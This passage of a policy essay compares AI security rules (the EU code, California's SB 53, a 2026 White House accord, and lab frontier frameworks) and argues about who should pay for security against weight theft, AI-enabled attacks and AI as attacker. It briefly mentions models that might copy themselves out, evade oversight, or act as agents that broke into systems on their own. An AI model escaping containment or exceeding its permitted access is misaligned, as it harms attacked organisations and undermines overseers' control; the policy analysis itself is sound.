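The code is most detailed about weights. Its measures include encryption, background checks, limits on output and a register of every copy. It doesn't set a minimum level on RAND's scale. Instead, each developer names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders and any others it should expect. A developer could therefore dispute whether it must plan for the most capable states. The weight security rules also don't apply to a model less capable than one the public can already download.

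The same rules treat models as possible insiders, requiring developers to sandbox models that might copy themselves out and to check training data for tampering. For AI as tool, the code lists large-scale cyberattack among four risks that every developer must assess, but it mentions filters and staged access only as examples of safeguards. The code also can't require a hospital to install a security fix.

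California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights and handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $78 million OpenAI reportedly spent training GPT-4.

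SB 53's definitions leave two large gaps. A developer has to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so it need not report a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service. The EU code, by contrast, calls for a report within five days when somebody takes a model's weights. SB 53 also counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the damage is enormous. If a criminal closely directed a model's attack on a hospital, the attack would probably not count.

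Lawyers are already trying to use the act against AI as attacker. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face break-in that accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own. If a court agrees, developers will have a much stronger reason to contain their agents.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways and monitor abilities that could help with cyberattacks. None of the four layers, as Mascellino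 reports them, deals with people stealing model weights. This omission is strange because at least two of the signatories reportedly can't keep out a leading state.

The companies have since agreed on dates, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
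| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

A company could meet every December deadline without changing how it runs a model, because it only has to hire an auditor by then, not pass an audit. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its main value may be that six companies have publicly accepted outside audits, which would make it awkward for them to oppose a law requiring such audits.

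OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were built around capability thresholds. When tests show that a model has reached a set level of a dangerous ability, the company is supposed to add safeguards. This approach suits theft and misuse, because a model that is better at hacking is both more attractive to thieves and more useful to criminals. It suits AI as attacker less well, because the summer's incidents depended on how models tended to behave as well as on what they could do. Anthropic's risk reports partly fill this gap by assessing misalignment separately.

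A company can also rewrite its own framework. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring large developers to publish any important change with a justification, but it doesn't stop them from choosing a weaker framework in the first place.

These four rules cover AI as tool least, because they all apply to developers, and most of the people who have to fix software, install updates and replace old equipment work elsewhere.

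### Who should pay and who should lead

The Trump administration wants companies to lead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms the administration offered them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President Vance has also praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

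The best argument for this view is that a few private companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, as participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting observed. They doubted that the US government's centre for testing AI had enough staff to act as a go-between. An agency that can't judge a developer's security would probably write rules that are easy to satisfy on paper.

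But companies don't have enough reason to pay for the security that everyone else needs. Ladish thought in 2024 that self-interest might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed, without much confidence, that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much while its competitors didn't would fall behind.

Suppose better security costs a developer $500 million, saves it $200 million in expected losses, and saves everyone else $600 million. The spending is worthwhile overall, but it leaves the developer $300 million worse off. A government could pay the developer that $300 million, or the law could make the developer liable for at least half of the harm to others. Under either policy, the developer would no longer lose money by improving its security.

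In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give states the leading role. They compare advanced AI with nuclear technology and say that governments must keep the weights of the most capable models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This goal conflicts with another part of their strategy, in which they expect rival states to deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They think such sabotage is relatively easy, but a developer that secured its weights to SL5 would also be much harder to sabotage by hacking, so states would have to rely more on threats of physical attack, which are far more dangerous to carry out.

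Ladish's talk favours a partnership in which government supplies money and experience with foreign spies, and companies supply knowledge of AI. The June 2026 order similarly calls for the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" to harden information systems, and to protect American intellectual property from theft, as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). But each side may wait for the other to pay. A partnership needs a fixed standard and an agreed share of the cost, and the accord provides neither.

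The case for each kind of payment depends on the class of risk. Liability fits AI as attacker best, because investigators can often trace a break-in to the company that ran the agent, and that company chose the agent's access. The experts at the Federation's meeting noted that liability, where it exists, has historically improved safety. Liability fits theft of weights poorly, since a hospital attacked two years after the theft may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. For weights, a required security level supported by some public money would work better, and the government could start by buying only from developers that meet it.

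For AI as tool, the organisations that most need to spend more on security often can't afford to. Making a small clinic liable for a stolen patient database won't help it hire a technician. Software companies and AI developers that profit from widely used open-source code could reasonably pay for its maintenance, but governments will probably have to pay for much of the security work in clinics and water companies.
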